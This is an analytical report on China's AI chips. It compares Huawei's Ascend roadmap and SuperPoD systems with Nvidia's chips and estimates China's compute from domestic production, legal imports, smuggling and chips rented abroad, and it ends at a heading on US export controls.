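Most of the Huawei figures appear in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. The 950PR's power figure is for a card with a slightly cut-down version of the chip. Rubin's 4-bit figure is for training, and Nvidia gives 50,000 for inference. The comparison uses an old Cambricon chip because the company has published little about its newer products.

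Chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, are also hard to compare with Huawei's or Nvidia's, because Alibaba describes their performance in multiples without giving a starting speed. It rates the M890 at three times the performance of its predecessor, and the next chip, the V900, at three times the M890. Alibaba calls the V900 the most powerful chip in China, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026). The V900 will have 216 gigabytes of memory, according to IT Masters Mag's *Alibaba presenta Zhenwu V900*, and should go into mass production in early 2027.

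The Ascend 950 has smaller logic dies than the 910C and is slower in 16-bit arithmetic, but it supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the 910C lacks. A developer who still trains in 16 bits would gain little from the newer chip except faster links and, in the 950DT, faster memory.

Chinese companies cannot legally import the B300, so weaker Nvidia chips are a more practical comparison for them. Huawei's 950DT matches the memory speed of the H20, the chip Nvidia weakened for China, and has more than three times its 8-bit speed. Compared with the H200, which Nvidia launched for other markets in 2024, the 950DT has half the 8-bit speed and slightly slower memory.

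### Does Nvidia lead by five to eight times?

A widely used figure for the gap comes from *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, said in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. He took the numbers from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls. Feith also urged Congress to pass a package of bills tightening them.

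The ratings in the table allow a check. Each entry below is Nvidia's figure divided by Huawei's.

| Measure | B300 and 950DT | Rubin and 950DT | Rubin and 960DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| 8-bit speed | 5 | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| 4-bit speed (training) | 7.5 | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| Memory speed | 2 | 5.5 | 2.3 |

Feith's "five to eight times" is accurate for low-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI, which does not share his policy agenda, calculates that a B300 sold outside a rack is 6.75 times as fast as a 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic. But the B300's memory is only twice as fast, and memory speed usually limits how fast a model produces its answer. Epoch AI assumes that a B300 costs about $40,000 and a 950DT about $20,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar and the same memory speed per dollar.

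The forecast of a 17-fold gap was reasonable in June, and Epoch AI also expected a gap of about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei then planned to launch the 960 in the last quarter of 2027, so Rubin would have competed with the 950 for most of the year. In September, Huawei moved the 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027. If it arrives on time, the gap that year will be about nine times. Nvidia's stronger Rubin Ultra could widen the gap again, but Epoch AI cites reports that its denser racks have been delayed to 2028.

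The 960DT may not matter much in early 2027. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, one quarter before the 960DT, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company admits it cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. Huawei could meet the 960DT's announced date with a first delivery in March while most Chinese buyers are still waiting for the 950DT. For those buyers, the gap would remain close to Feith's figure of 17 times.

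### Huawei's roadmap to 2029

Huawei announced the new dates at its annual conference in Shanghai in September 2026. After the 960DT, it plans the 960PR for the third quarter of 2027, the 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029. The 970 should reach 3,600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 14,000 trillion 4-bit ones. Huawei's preliminary figures for the 980 are twice as high.

At the previous year's conference, Xu (2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*) promised that the 970 would perform 4,000 trillion 8-bit or 8,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Huawei has since lowered the 8-bit target by a tenth and raised the 4-bit target by three quarters. The change mainly helps inference, since developers rarely train large models in 4 bits.

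Replacing the 950DT with the 960DT would give Huawei fewer chips, each twice as fast, and roughly the same total compute. The 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950, according to Epoch AI, so most of the extra speed has to come from putting more silicon in each package, and a chip with twice as much silicon uses about twice as many wafers. The 960DT also needs twice the 950DT's 144 GB of memory, and memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's production. Both chips perform 6.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each gigabyte of memory, compared with 61 trillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

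Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend 970 to be the first Ascend chip that comes close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. That would leave Huawei's individual chips about four years behind Nvidia's in late 2028, the same gap as now.

### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei's main answer is the SuperPoD, a group of chips with links fast enough for software to treat the group almost as one machine. The version now in wide use has 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, and its cloud form is called CloudMatrix 384. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 910C systems, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026).

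Xu puts the 384-chip system at 300,000 trillion operations a second. He does not give the precision, but the figure works out to 780 trillion per chip, which is the 910C's 16-bit speed. An Nvidia rack with 72 B300s reaches 180,000 trillion at 16-bit precision. Huawei's system therefore provides 1.7 times as much compute with 5.3 times as many chips.

The links matter because each chip holds only part of a large model and has to pass intermediate results to the others, sometimes after every layer. Huawei's links carry 400 gigabytes a second per chip, less than half the speed of Nvidia's within a rack. But Huawei's links keep that speed across all 16 racks, while Nvidia's drop to a quarter of Huawei's speed when data leave the rack. A job that needs constant communication among 200 chips may therefore suit Huawei's system better.

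Mixture-of-experts models consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips gives each chip fewer weights to store and read, which helps make up for slow memory. The chips then exchange many small messages, so quick delivery matters more than the capacity of any one link.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is supposed to connect up to 8,192 chips. Xu claimed it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's competing system, a single rack of 72 Rubins. But the SuperPoD uses 114 times as many chips, and seven of Nvidia's racks could provide the same compute. At this size Huawei also gives up the guarantee that all chips can communicate at full speed at once. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD, and distant chips have to share the connections between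 groups. Huawei says each chip can send 1 terabyte a second into this network, but Epoch AI points out that much less may arrive at the other end.

It is not clear how many full-sized systems exist. Huawei says the Atlas 950 is in large-scale commercial use, but Tom's Hardware reports that the one it showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the maximum. Huawei's plans for the next generation also look more modest. In 2025 Xu described a system of 15,488 Ascend 960s, while the Atlas 960E that Huawei presented a year later connects up to 4,096.

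### The cost in power and failures

Copper cables work over only a few metres at these speeds, so a system spread over many racks needs optical links, which turn electrical signals into light and back. The Atlas 960E would have needed about 48,000 conventional optical modules. Heute's *Huawei zeigt KI-Supercomputer mit 4.096 Prozessoren* (2026) reports that Huawei will instead use about 5,500 larger units of its own, placed closer to the processors, and expects to save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip.

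More parts also mean more failures. If a module lasted 100 years on average, a system with 48,000 of them would still lose more than one a day. A single failure can stop a training run because the other chips are left waiting for results, and engineers may have to restart from the last saved copy. Xu says Huawei's links detect a fault and switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds, and that its optical connections are 100 times as reliable as before. The company claims 99.8 percent availability for the Atlas 960E, which would mean about 17 hours of downtime a year. Customers have not published independent measurements that could verify these claims.

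The weaker chips themselves also use more power for the same work. Huawei's 950PR card needs up to 600 watts for about 800 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.75 watts per trillion, compared with 0.28 for the B300. China can offset some of this with cheap electricity, but the purchase price of the chips matters far more, as a rough comparison shows. Five 950DTs match the 8-bit speed of one B300. The comparison assumes that each 950DT draws 600 watts, that both sides run their chips for four years, and that electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 10 cents in the United States.

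| | One B300 | Five 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, at Epoch AI's assumed prices | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Power | 1.4 kW | 3 kW |
| Electricity over four years | $4,900 | $5,300 |

Halving the price of power almost cancels the difference in electricity bills, but the Chinese operator still pays $60,000 more for chips. The Huawei system would be more than twice as expensive even if electricity were free. The operator also needs more buildings, cooling and network equipment, and plentiful power doesn't help a company that cannot get enough chips. Huawei compares much better when memory speed matters most, because two 950DTs then match one B300 at the same price and probably with similar power. Cheap electricity is therefore most useful for serving models to users.

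### CUDA, CANN and moving a model

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and CANN, first released in 2018, is Huawei's equivalent. Developers usually write models in a framework such as PyTorch rather than directly in CUDA or CANN. The framework breaks the model into basic operations, such as matrix multiplication. For each operation, CUDA or CANN supplies a kernel, a small program tuned to the chip.

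An ordinary model may need few changes to run on an Ascend, because CANN works with PyTorch, Triton, vLLM and other common tools, according to Huawei (2026). Frontier developers face more work. They write many of their own kernels for Nvidia's chips and have to rewrite them for Huawei's. They also have to divide the model among the chips differently, because the memory and the links between them are different. Then they have to compare the two versions' results, since small rounding errors can build up over weeks of training and ruin a model. Errors in inference are usually easier to find, because an engineer can run the same question on both systems.

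Chinese chipmakers have become quick at getting new models to run on their chips, which is the easier part of supporting them. Global Times (2026) reported that more than ten chipmakers had their chips ready for SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B on the day of its release in November 2026. This shows that the chips could run a small model, but not how fast. The same article cites CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, as saying that moving models between chips is expensive because each maker's software is relatively closed. A developer leaving Nvidia therefore can't assume that work done for Huawei's chips will carry over to those from Cambricon or T-Head.

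Huawei has tried to attract outside programmers by publishing CANN's source code. 李 (2026) reports in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* that CANN has more than 5,000 active developers a month and that 61 percent now come from outside Huawei. The Ascend 950 should also be easier to program. Earlier Ascends applied one instruction to a long row of numbers, while the 950 can also run many small threads that take different paths through a program, as Nvidia's chips do. But existing users may need to do a major redesign of code tuned for the 910C to make good use of the new chip.

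Better software can add as much compute as a new chip. 李 relays Huawei's claim that clusters of 100,000 chips now use 35 percent of their peak speed for the model's own calculations, up from 20 percent, which would mean the same chips do 75 percent more useful work. The figure comes from a product launch and lacks details of the model or the test, so it is better treated as a target than a measurement.

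### Training frontier models on Chinese chips

Most leading Chinese laboratories train on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones to serve the finished models, The Straits Times reported in September 2026. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models. A claim that a model "runs on Chinese chips" often refers only to serving, not training. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash processed 62 trillion tokens on 100,000 Chinese chips in an inference trial before its release, though Global Times cites the model as an example of the growing use of domestic chips in training.

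In the best-known attempt to train a model on Ascend chips, DeepSeek could not complete a run, even though Huawei sent its own engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI identifies the model as R2, not the later V4. Neither company appears to have published a technical account, so it is hard to tell whether the chips, the links between them or the software caused the failure. The failure is evidence that a very capable team with the manufacturer's help could not make the system work at the time, but it is weaker evidence about the Ascend 950 or the current version of CANN.

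China Telecom has since pretrained a model with 285 billion parameters, or weights, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a paper from its Xingchen AGI Lab. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) VietTimes, relaying the South China Morning Post, identifies the model as Xing4.1-Preview. The 910C is good at multiplying large matrices but weaker at other calculations, and it has relatively slow memory, so the engineers chose 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones. This made training about 10 percent faster. They gained another 16 percent by no longer assigning different layers to different groups of chips.

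The size of the cluster also caused problems. Ordinary processors send work to the AI chips, and if one processor is late, thousands of chips may have to wait. Reserving processor cores for this job raised training speed by only 1 to 2 percent on 512 chips but by 5 to 10 percent on 8,192. A frontier run with several times as many chips would probably expose more such delays.

Xing4.1-Preview's training run was still well short of frontier scale. The model uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Assuming China Telecom used 15 trillion tokens, the run took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The cluster could do that in nine days at 30 percent of its peak speed. Twenty thousand H100s running for three months at the same efficiency would perform about 30 times as many operations.

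China Telecom is the only source for all of this. It is a state-owned company that has invested in Huawei's ecosystem for years, but the detail in its paper makes the run believable. The paper reports speed and has no section on how well the model performs. VietTimes describes Xing4.1-Preview as open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, but the paper mentions the release of only a smaller, 29-billion-parameter model. Outsiders with the weights could test the model's abilities but not verify which chips trained it.

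Alibaba made the more ambitious claim when it told investors on 19 November 2026 that it is training its next generation of Qwen models on its own chips, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*. VietTimes adds that the company expects most of its future models to rely entirely on domestic chips, from pretraining through later refinement. That report is also based on reporting by the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, so it is not independent confirmation. Alibaba has reason to be careful about what it tells investors, but it also wants cloud customers to trust T-Head's chips.

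Neither report gives the number of T-Head chips or the share of the training they do. Alibaba could be pretraining its largest model on these chips alone, or using them for some models or stages and Nvidia chips for the rest. This matters because Alibaba's current flagship, Qwen 3.8 Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as China Telecom's model. A successor of that size, pretrained entirely on T-Head chips and competitive in independent tests, would be much stronger evidence than anything Chinese companies have shown so far.

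## How many chips China has and where they come from

Even if Chinese chips prove good enough to train a frontier model, Chinese companies will need a great many of them. Most estimates for 2026 put China's output at 1 to 5 percent of the compute in American companies' chips. China can use a larger share of the world's total compute, roughly an eighth, because its companies have also imported foreign chips, bought smuggled ones and rented others abroad.

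### Output in 2026

The most widely quoted forecast comes from the Institute for Progress, which expected Huawei to make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 and American companies to make 6.89 million. At the institute's rate of 3.8 H100-equivalents per B300-equivalent, Huawei would make 240,000 to 610,000 H100-equivalents, about 1 to 2 percent of the American total of 26 million. The low figure is from SemiAnalysis, which expected Huawei's output to fall from 146,000 B300-equivalents in 2025 because of manufacturing bottlenecks, and the high figure is from Bloomberg, which expected output to rise from 95,000. Such forecasts mostly rest on models of factory capacity, not on evidence of finished chips. Even for 2025, which was nearly over when the institute published its paper, five analysts' estimates of Huawei's output ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents.

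Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has also estimated chip smuggling, gave a lower figure of about 40,000 B300-equivalents (range 25,000 to 200,000), or about 100,000 H100-equivalents (range 60,000 to 500,000). He assumed that China makes plenty of logic dies but lacks the HBM to turn them into finished chips.

Epoch AI, whose estimate is the newest and highest, expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. These would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, just under 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents it expects from Nvidia. The breakdown below converts Epoch's chip counts to H100-equivalents using published chip speeds, so its total differs slightly from Epoch's.

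| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 350,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Huawei's decision to build a chip without HBM explains much of the difference from the earlier forecasts. Without foreign memory, Huawei would make about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is within the Institute for Progress' range and at the top of Grunewald's.

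Huawei's chip output has surprised analysts more than its computing power relative to Nvidia's. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations tested what it called very aggressive assumptions, including that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is now 800,000. The council also assumed two million chips for 2026 and still found that Huawei would produce only 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

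Huawei's expected revenue looks low for 1.5 million chips. The company forecast $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. That would be only $8,000 per chip, while Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT. The cheaper 950PR makes up half the total and Huawei may keep some chips for its own cloud, which could explain the gap, but the number sold could also be lower.

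### Other Chinese makers and market shares

All of these estimates cover Huawei alone. The Institute for Progress cites a claim by the broker Bernstein that other Chinese designers together make half as much as Huawei. Adding them would raise the institute's estimate to between 1.3 and 3.5 percent of American output. ChinaTalk counted the chips that each company had sold by various dates, mostly in 2025.

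| Designer | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 71,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 26,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 27,000 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 195,000 | 37,000 |

The smaller makers have sold almost as many chips as Huawei, but their chips are so much weaker that their total compute is only 29 percent of Huawei's. Bernstein's figure of "half" could therefore be too high if it refers to compute.

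Chinese production looks much larger when measured by market share. Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier, according to figures from the broker Everbright Securities in the Hindustan Times. The bank UBS expects domestic makers to supply nearly 90 percent of that market in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. These are shares of sales inside China, so they can rise without Chinese factories making more chips. If domestic makers sell 40 chips and foreign makers sell 60, the domestic share is 40 percent, and it rises to 100 percent if the foreign sales stop, even though buyers then get only 40 chips. Something like this has been happening, since Nvidia's share has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Sales figures also usually leave out smuggled chips and rented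 compute.

### Domestic chips and dies from TSMC

ChinaTalk estimates the total for domestic chips at about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. This estimate is more reliable than those for smuggled or rented compute because it draws on company reports and Epoch AI's data for Huawei. Most of the uncertainty is about each chip's performance.

Many of these "domestic" chips contain foreign logic dies. TSMC is not allowed to make advanced chips for Huawei, but it deals only with the customer that places the order, and that customer can pass the wafers on. According to Epoch AI, Huawei obtained roughly $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers this way in 2024 through the company Sophgo. SemiAnalysis calls a stockpile of such dies a die bank.

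At an illustrative price of $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would have bought Huawei 50,000 wafers from TSMC. With 80 dies per wafer and half of them working, Huawei would have had two million good dies. In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 610,000 910Cs, with two each, which required about 1.5 million dies. TSMC could therefore have supplied the logic dies for every Ascend of that period, which would be consistent with all known teardowns finding foreign dies. The real price and yield may have been different, and SMIC certainly made some dies.

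This route may still be partly open. Feith warned in June 2026 that another gap in the rules might let Chinese companies order advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung. Grunewald listed Ascends made abroad through intermediaries as one of China's smaller sources of chips for 2026.

### Legal imports

Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips until October 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker versions for China each time the United States tightened its rules. Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue, so analysts can estimate these sales better than they can estimate chips from any other foreign source. The figures below are from ChinaTalk and rely heavily on Epoch AI's data.

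| Chip | Period of sale | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020–2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 2022–2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 2022–2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024–April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | from 2020 | 36,000 | 22,000 |

The total is about 463,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. Chinese buyers received 13 times as many H20s as H800s, but the H20s added only twice as much compute. The A100 figure is the least certain of the Nvidia figures, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and analysts have to guess China's share. ChinaTalk seems to overrate the MI308X, which it describes as AMD's equivalent of the H20 but counts as two thirds of an H100. AMD sold too few for this to affect the total much.

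Until recently, legal imports were larger than domestic production. In 2024, Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million chips to China while Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

No H200s are known to have been legally delivered to mainland China so far, although President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales. A new rule after that decision could have permitted exports of up to a million chips, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Nvidia had received licences by March 2026 and was restarting production, but Tom's Hardware reported that shipments had stalled. China had not received any H200s by April, according to Feith, and by December Beijing was in effect blocking them. The Hindustan Times reports that a large number may be in storage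 in Hong Kong but gives no count.

### How chips are smuggled and how many there are

In a typical smuggling operation, a company outside China orders Nvidia servers, claiming to need them for its own data centre. Brokers then send the servers on to China, where dealers sell them fairly openly because selling chips under US export control is not illegal there. The known cases range from a student with six A100s to an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. One broker, who calls himself William, arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker. The order was so large that Nvidia sent people to check that the equipment had been properly installed.

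Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways, because each chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then find a buyer. The first method starts with indictments and press investigations of chips that were diverted or went missing, which cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. The alleged scheme at the server maker Supermicro (about 141,000) and the Megaspeed case (about 111,000) make up about nine tenths of these.

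Epoch AI then reduces this figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment alleges that a front company bought servers worth $2.5 billion and that most went on to China, but it explicitly traces only $510 million worth there. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the servers. It then scales the result up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists find about 25 percent of the total, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. It bases this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

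A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on these guesses. If three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the others reached China, about 190,000 H100-equivalents remain. With reports 80 percent accurate and a quarter of smuggling detected, the total is

190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000. In the simplified version, leaving out Megaspeed lowers the total to about 430,000, and assuming a detection rate of 50 percent halves it.

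The other method estimates sales in China's grey market. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, for which its usual range is 204 to 12,000. If 75 dealers each sold 1,600 chips, they would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch AI then adds about a fifth for companies that arrange their own smuggling. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

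Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than either method's own, partly because averaging makes extreme results rarer. The narrowing is reasonable if the two methods have different errors, but they share some evidence, including several of the same cases, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

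ChinaTalk's median is lower, at 452,000, mainly because it assumes a smaller share of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's powerful new Blackwells. News of the Supermicro indictment raised its estimate for that year alone by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have much more reason to hide shipments from Malaysian officials than from Chinese ones. At the price per unit of compute in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade figures also differ for reasons other than smuggling, and not all servers are AI servers, but the gap supports the view that smuggling through Malaysia was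 large.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, has a large effect on the smuggling estimates, but nobody has publicly shown that its missing chips reached China. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department described their investigation in a joint statement on 17 November. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export violations, after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

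The statement announces no charges against Megaspeed or Huang, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes. It mentions only criminal conduct that "may have occurred". The two departments also say prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed and Huang since February 2025 over possible false declarations related to server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. Megaspeed told them that Huang left in August 2025. The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Malaysia is separately investigating whether anyone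 re-exported the chips.

The suspicion about Megaspeed is based on Bloomberg figures, cited by Epoch AI, that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The chips Nvidia found may also add to China's compute, because Megaspeed rents capacity in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. Megaspeed's purchases could therefore be split between two parts of the total, with the missing chips counted as smuggled and the rest as remote access.

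### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without importing them by renting compute in a foreign data centre. Its engineers send their programs and data there, run the programs and download the results. US export controls generally allowed this before the new rule of 16 November 2026, so Chinese companies could legally use Nvidia chips that they were barred from buying.

Rented compute is the hardest source to measure because private companies hold the customer lists. ChinaTalk asked the four large American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. It instead estimated ranges for known projects, including the ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor and sites used by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia. It then added an allowance for undiscovered projects. Its median estimate is 1.03 million H100-equivalents,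 with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated lower and upper bounds for these rentals. The lower bound, based on reported rentals, is about 670,000 H100-equivalents. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves 16 million, and removing what American frontier laboratories use leaves 11 million. Further deductions leave about 9 million available for rent. Chinese companies would have to rent all of this to reach the upper bound, so it is a poor guide to actual use. King considers a figure near 670,000 more likely if press reports are accurate.

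By late 2026 the amount was probably higher. Grunewald expected ByteDance and Oracle's largest joint cluster to reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents, or 625,000 H100-equivalents, at a single site in the summer. Chinese companies also seem to use foreign data centres to train models, not only to serve users. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* quotes from a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips abroad. If those reports are correct, ChinaTalk was too pessimistic about using this compute for training.

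Some of the chips abroad may belong to Chinese companies. According to Feith, a gap in US rules apparently allowed their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore to buy servers with Blackwell chips from May 2025 until the end of May 2026. Such chips are part of China's stock, although they are neither imported nor smuggled. ChinaTalk counts clusters that Chinese companies build abroad as remote access, which makes sense for measuring usable compute but understates what China owns.

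### Why the totals differ

ChinaTalk adds up its four sources as follows:

904,000 domestic + 463,000 legal imports + 452,000 smuggled + 1,026,000 remote ≈ 2.8 million

Its 90 percent range is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. The total makes no deduction for chips that have worn out.

Estimates of the smuggled share vary widely. Dividing Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 by ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million gives 24 percent. Epoch AI says "roughly a third", and the Institute for Progress says a fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. These shares are compatible once the same things are counted, because Epoch AI's total includes only chips in China and not those in foreign data centres. The table combines Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling with ChinaTalk's figures for domestic chips and legal imports, and varies only the amount of rented compute.

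| What the total includes | Total, in H100-equivalents | Smuggled | Rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in China only | 2.0 million | 33% | – |
| With King's lower figure for rentals | 2.7 million | 24% | 25% |
| With ChinaTalk's figure for rentals | 3.1 million | 22% | 34% |

The first row reproduces Epoch AI's figure of a third. With King's lower figure, rentals come to a quarter of the total, close to the "nearly a quarter" that the Institute for Progress gives for remote access. The institute's share for smuggling is lower than Epoch AI's, probably because the two figures have different dates. Epoch AI's stops at the end of 2025, while the newspaper printed the institute's shares in December 2026. Another year of growing domestic production would reduce the smuggled share even if smuggling had not declined. The newspaper gives neither the institute's total nor its date, so this is a guess.

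ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate is 16 percent of its total. The 24 percent figure comes from dividing Epoch AI's larger estimate by a total that includes ChinaTalk's smaller one.

A second ChinaTalk analysis also reached 2.8 million, starting from the compute that Chinese companies need to train and serve their models. The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The ChinaTalk calculation finds a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents and then assumes that China's chips are doing useful work only 20 percent of the time:

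558,000 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million

The second estimate would be 1.9 million at a utilization rate of 30 percent and 5.6 million at 10 percent. It was made separately from the first, but it depends almost entirely on a utilization rate taken from conversations and other people's estimates.

A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) If this refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.6 million H100s, reasonably close to the 2 million in the first row of the table. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only 800,000.

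### China's share of the world's compute

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than an eighth of a worldwide total of 20 million. That total includes only chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Adding Chinese chips lowers China's share of the world's usable compute to about 13 percent. Its share is about 10 percent counting only chips in China.

American cloud providers own about 16 million H100-equivalents, or 80 percent of the American-designed total, according to King. Chinese companies rent some of this compute. If we exclude those rentals and add Chinese chips to the world total, the American share is closer to three quarters. The Institute for Progress also assumes that American buyers get 75 percent of the American chips that do not go to China.

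These shares describe the end of 2025, and the world's stock is growing fast. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world's entire stock at the start of the year. China's stock would grow by 80 percent in 2026 if Huawei added 880,000 H100-equivalents, other Chinese makers added 29 percent as many, and smugglers brought in about 480,000, as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025. China's share of the world's compute would still fall from about 10 to 8 percent.

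### A forecast for 2026

Grunewald expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 (range 150,000 to 600,000), or about 800,000 H100-equivalents, not counting rentals. He thought legal H200s would supply about 60 percent of the total, or 480,000 chips, and domestic Ascends about 25 percent. Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through intermediaries would supply the rest. A quarter of his total is twice his central estimate for Huawei's output, possibly because his range for that output is lopsided, with an average well above its midpoint.

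The H200s in Grunewald's forecast did not reach the mainland. If Chinese companies already own the chips in Hong Kong, the forecast was partly right about purchases, but not about usable compute. Grunewald seems to have underestimated Huawei. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei would exceed the total he expected from all sources, and the 500,000 that need no foreign memory would be more than twice what he expected from domestic Ascends. China may therefore have acquired at least as much compute in 2026 as he predicted, but with Huawei's chips in place of Nvidia's.

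## How United States export controls work

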